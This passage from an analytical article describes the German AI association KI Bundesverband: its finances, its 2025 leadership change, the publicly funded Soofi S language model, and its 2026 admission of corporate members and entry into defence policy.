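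Some of the early disclosures are also incomplete or hard to reconcile. For 2022, the original association reported no public grant above €20,000, although its accounts show €45,761 for OpenGPT-X. AKI's entry in the Lobbyregister, *Akademie für künstliche Intelligenz AKI gGmbH* (2024), reports no gift above €20,000 for the same year, while its accounts show €187,000 in donations. The entry covers only March to December, so a large gift earlier in the year could explain the difference. Later entries are more detailed and name the main donor.

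The association's members approve its budget and annual accounts, but the statutes give them no separate vote on a subsidiary's budget. In 2024 they therefore voted directly on how to use a little over €100,000, while the board and the managing directors oversaw almost €1.4 million at the subsidiary, AKI.

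## The change of leadership in 2025 and the opening to large companies

At their meeting in November 2025, the members of the KI Bundesverband elected Rasmus Rothe to succeed Jörg Bienert. They also changed the statutes so that established companies with their own AI teams could join.

### The new board

The board's term runs until 2028. Only Andreas Blattmann and Philipp Müller were new to the board. The KI Bundesverband announced a portfolio for each of Rothe's four colleagues on it.

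| Board member | Company | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmus Rothe | Merantix (venture studio) | chair |
| Robert Kilian | Noxtua (AI for legal work) | regulation and finance |
| Andreas Blattmann | Black Forest Labs (image-generation models) | technology and innovation |
| Philipp Müller | Signatrix (computer vision for shops) | project acquisition and business |
| Annika von Mutius | Empion (recruitment software) | government relations and public affairs |

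Blattmann had experience that most German AI founders lack. After doing research at Stability AI, Nvidia and two German universities, he co-founded a company that trains its own foundation models and sells them worldwide. Kilian, Müller and von Mutius each work for a company that applies AI to one line of business. No board member came from a manufacturer, a bank or a retailer, although the association's members had just opened it to such companies. Representatives of the newly admitted companies cannot stand for the board until 2028 unless a seat falls vacant.

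The statutes recommend, but do not require, that the board include at least two women. The election therefore did not break them, although von Mutius has been the only woman on the board since Vanessa Just left.

### The new management

Daniel Abbou stayed on as managing director, and Bienert and Just became his deputies. In its election announcement, the association explained only that the two were moving into operational roles after several years on the board. It issued a separate press release on the restructuring.

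Bienert had led the board that supervises the management, and since the move he has worked under a board led by Rothe. Under the statutes that the KI Bundesverband published in January 2026, the board appoints the managers and can dismiss one early only by a unanimous vote.

Bienert's exact rank is less clear. His speaker profile at Rise of AI lists him as co-managing director, which would put him level with Abbou, but the association itself announced him as a deputy. The Lobbyregister entry of 29 June 2026 also suggests the lower rank, since it lists the five board members and Abbou as authorised to represent the association, but not Bienert or Just. The Lobbyregister (2024) had included Stefanie Baade when she was deputy, so the association did not leave deputies out as a rule. Bienert and Just are also missing from the list of people who lobby for the association, and neither runs its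 subsidiary, AKI.

### Bienert and the Soofi language model

Since leaving the presidency, Bienert has worked mainly on the publicly funded language model he had long called for. He runs the Center for Sovereign AI through LEAM GmbH and leads Soofi (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models).

The federal economics ministry is funding Soofi with €20 million until the end of July 2026, according to the KI Bundesverband's *Rückenwind für die KI-Entwicklung in Deutschland und Europa* (2025). The money comes from the EU's recovery programme, NextGenerationEU (Soofi, 2026). The L3S research centre in Hannover, one of the partners, says on its page *soofi* that the project runs from September 2025 to August 2026. The researchers therefore had about a year, whereas the OpenGPT-X consortium took almost three years to release a much smaller model.

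The other research partners are two Fraunhofer institutes, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the University of Würzburg, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the Berliner Hochschule für Technik. Two start-ups, ellamind and Merantix Momentum, also take part. The KI Bundesverband leads the consortium; the lobby register lists AKI in that role.

The association coordinates a public project that includes Merantix Momentum, a company close to both the association's chair and its former president. The ministry awarded the grant, and Merantix Momentum has relevant expertise, but the association represents several hundred other AI companies that might have wanted to take part. Neither of the project's two main announcements explains how the partners chose the start-ups.

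The original goal was an open model with 100 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. The partners also planned a version for multi-step reasoning and initial applications using AI agents. Leibniz University Hannover gave Deutsche Telekom a contract worth tens of millions for the computing (Deutsche Telekom, 2025). If the university pays for this out of the grant, at least half the grant goes to computing.

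In June 2026 the consortium presented Soofi S, which it called the first of a family of models. Soofi S has about 30 billion parameters, less than a third of the planned number. It activates only about 3 billion of them for each token (a fragment of text or code), so it needs less computing power to run. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues trained it between 24 March and 13 May at Telekom's new computing centre in Munich, as they describe in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). They used up to 512 Nvidia processors and about 27 trillion tokens, with a deliberately high share of German.

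The team compared Soofi S with 15 other open models. It had the best overall scores for programming in both German and English. On general tests, it matched models with 14 to 27 billion parameters that use every parameter for each token, and with long documents it produced text eight to nine times as fast as they did. It beat every other European model in the comparison that was designed for independence from foreign suppliers. These are strong results for a one-year project, although the comparison did not include the leading commercial systems.

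Soofi S is less independent of American technology than the word "sovereign" suggests. Droste and colleagues adopted the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and trained the model with Nvidia's software on Nvidia's chips. They kept the architecture unchanged so that existing programs could run the model immediately and so that they could measure the effect of their German data against an otherwise identical design. The work made Germany more independent in training data, operation and know-how, but not in hardware.

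The release took longer than the June announcement implied. In July, Soofi's website, *Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models*, still said that the model had not been generally released and invited companies to apply for tests. By 7 September anyone could download it, according to *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026), an article on deutschland.de. The consortium had also promised versions for dialogue and for AI agents. The grant was due to end before the consortium had presented a model of the size first planned.

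In mid-June 2026, an American authority blocked companies outside the United States from accessing Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. This gave Bienert a new argument for the project. Bienert told Ermisch that the block had been a wake-up call and that European companies, public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure had to take the risk seriously.

The episode supports his case better than his earlier warnings of a monopoly, because a supplier cannot switch off a model that a company has downloaded to its own servers. However, Soofi S could not replace a leading commercial model for the hardest tasks, and other downloadable models offer the same protection. Bienert answers that Soofi also publishes the data needed to recreate its model. This matters most to users who must show an auditor how a system was made. Other users will probably care more about quality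 and price.

### The new membership clause

The statutes of January 2026 put into effect the members' decision to admit established companies. They changed four points in the definition of an ordinary member given in the statutes that the KI Bundesverband published in 2023.

| Point | 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's activity devoted to AI | "a substantial part" | "a part" |
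| Type of activity | development, sale or application | development or sale |
| In-house AI teams | not mentioned | included if the AI development department has at least ten full-time employees |
| Administrative seat | should be in Germany | must be in Germany |

Removing the word "substantial" widens eligibility the most. A large software company that earns 2% of its revenue from an AI product now qualifies, whatever the size of its AI team. The ten-employee rule is another way to qualify, mainly relevant to companies that develop AI for their own use but do not sell it. An engine manufacturer with ten AI developers can join even if AI plays little part in its core business.

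The removal of "application", by contrast, narrows who can join. Under the old clause, a company that bought all its AI from others could join if using it made up a substantial part of its business. Now it must develop or sell AI itself. Rothe made the same distinction in June 2026, when he described the new members as companies that help shape AI rather than only use it.

The stricter rule on the administrative seat excludes companies run from abroad. It does not clearly exclude a German subsidiary of an American technology group if the subsidiary is a separate legal entity with its own management in Germany. The association's managers can still reject such a subsidiary, because nobody has a right to join.

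### The first corporate members

On 15 June 2026 the KI Bundesverband announced its first 15 corporate members and said it was opening to large companies for the first time. The best known are the coffee and consumer-goods retailer Tchibo, the engine manufacturer DEUTZ, the IT company CANCOM and Atruvia, which provides IT for Germany's cooperative banks. Lechler, which makes spray nozzles, also joined.

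Most of the others sell software or IT services, including the database company Exasol and the software developers Accso and Explicatis. The first intake therefore brought in more technology suppliers than traditional industrial companies. Members do not have to be large, because the statutes set a minimum size only for the AI department, not for the company. A business with 50 employees can qualify if ten of them develop AI.

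The association calls the new category "corporate member", a term that does not appear in the statutes' membership clause. Under that clause, companies with their own AI departments are ordinary members, all of whom have equal rights. Tchibo therefore has one vote, like a start-up with five employees, and its managers can stand for the board. A member can cast proxy votes for at most three others, which makes it hard for a few companies to collect a majority.

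The statutes do not set fees for corporate members, and the members' meeting may charge large companies more. Its fee schedule can also set how many people a member may send to working groups. A company that pays a higher fee could therefore gain more influence over the drafting of the association's positions, but it would not get more votes.

### The case for the opening and the objection to it

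When he was elected, Rothe argued that German industry needed to be connected with the country's most innovative AI companies. He thought this connection would decide whether Europe kept the economic value of AI and produced new global champions. In June 2026 he said that Germany faced deep economic problems and that consistent use of AI in industry was the key to solving them.

In 2018, members complained that industrial customers were inattentive and slow, which supports his view. Start-ups now meet some of these potential customers in the same working groups. Companies with ten AI developers are also promising customers, because they have people who can judge a new product and fit it into existing systems.

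But the same ten developers can also build a product that the company might otherwise have bought from a start-up, and start-ups hire from the same small pool of specialists. Developers and users of AI also want different things from politicians. The association's demands, listed in AKI's entry in the Lobbyregister, include new laws that would let the state award contracts specifically to German AI companies. An AI start-up in Berlin would gain from this. CANCOM, which also resells the products of large American manufacturers, has less reason to want it, and a manufacturer that wants the best available model might oppose any similar preference in the private sector.

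The two sides are closer on regulation than they first appear. The EU's AI Act places most of the duties for high-risk systems on the company that develops them, so companies that only use these systems have an interest in strict obligations for their suppliers. But a manufacturer that develops such a system for its own use also has the developer's duties, and would share the start-ups' wish for simple procedures. Both sides would also benefit from the association's proposed AI voucher, which would subsidise cooperation between AI companies and established businesses.

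With 15 votes among more than 600 members, the newcomers cannot change the association's course by themselves. Their fees are a more likely source of influence. If large companies come to pay a big share of the association's fees, the board will find it harder to take positions those companies dislike, even though the start-ups keep their majority. The KI Bundesverband would also become less distinct from its older competitor Bitkom, which already represents both suppliers and large users of technology.

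### Defence and security

Under the new board, the association has also taken up security policy. By December 2025 it had a new working group on defence, led by Simon Sack, whose company uses AI to help arms manufacturers improve production, according to Security.Table's *Simon Sack* (2025).

On 7 May 2026 the association called for a national AI safety institute focused on AI-assisted cyberattacks. In June Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an AI security institute. The TÜV-Verband, which represents technical inspection companies, welcomed the decision and asked for close ties between the institute's research and industrial practice. The short gap between the KI Bundesverband's call and the government's decision is weak evidence of the association's influence, because Britain already had a similar institute that could serve as a model.
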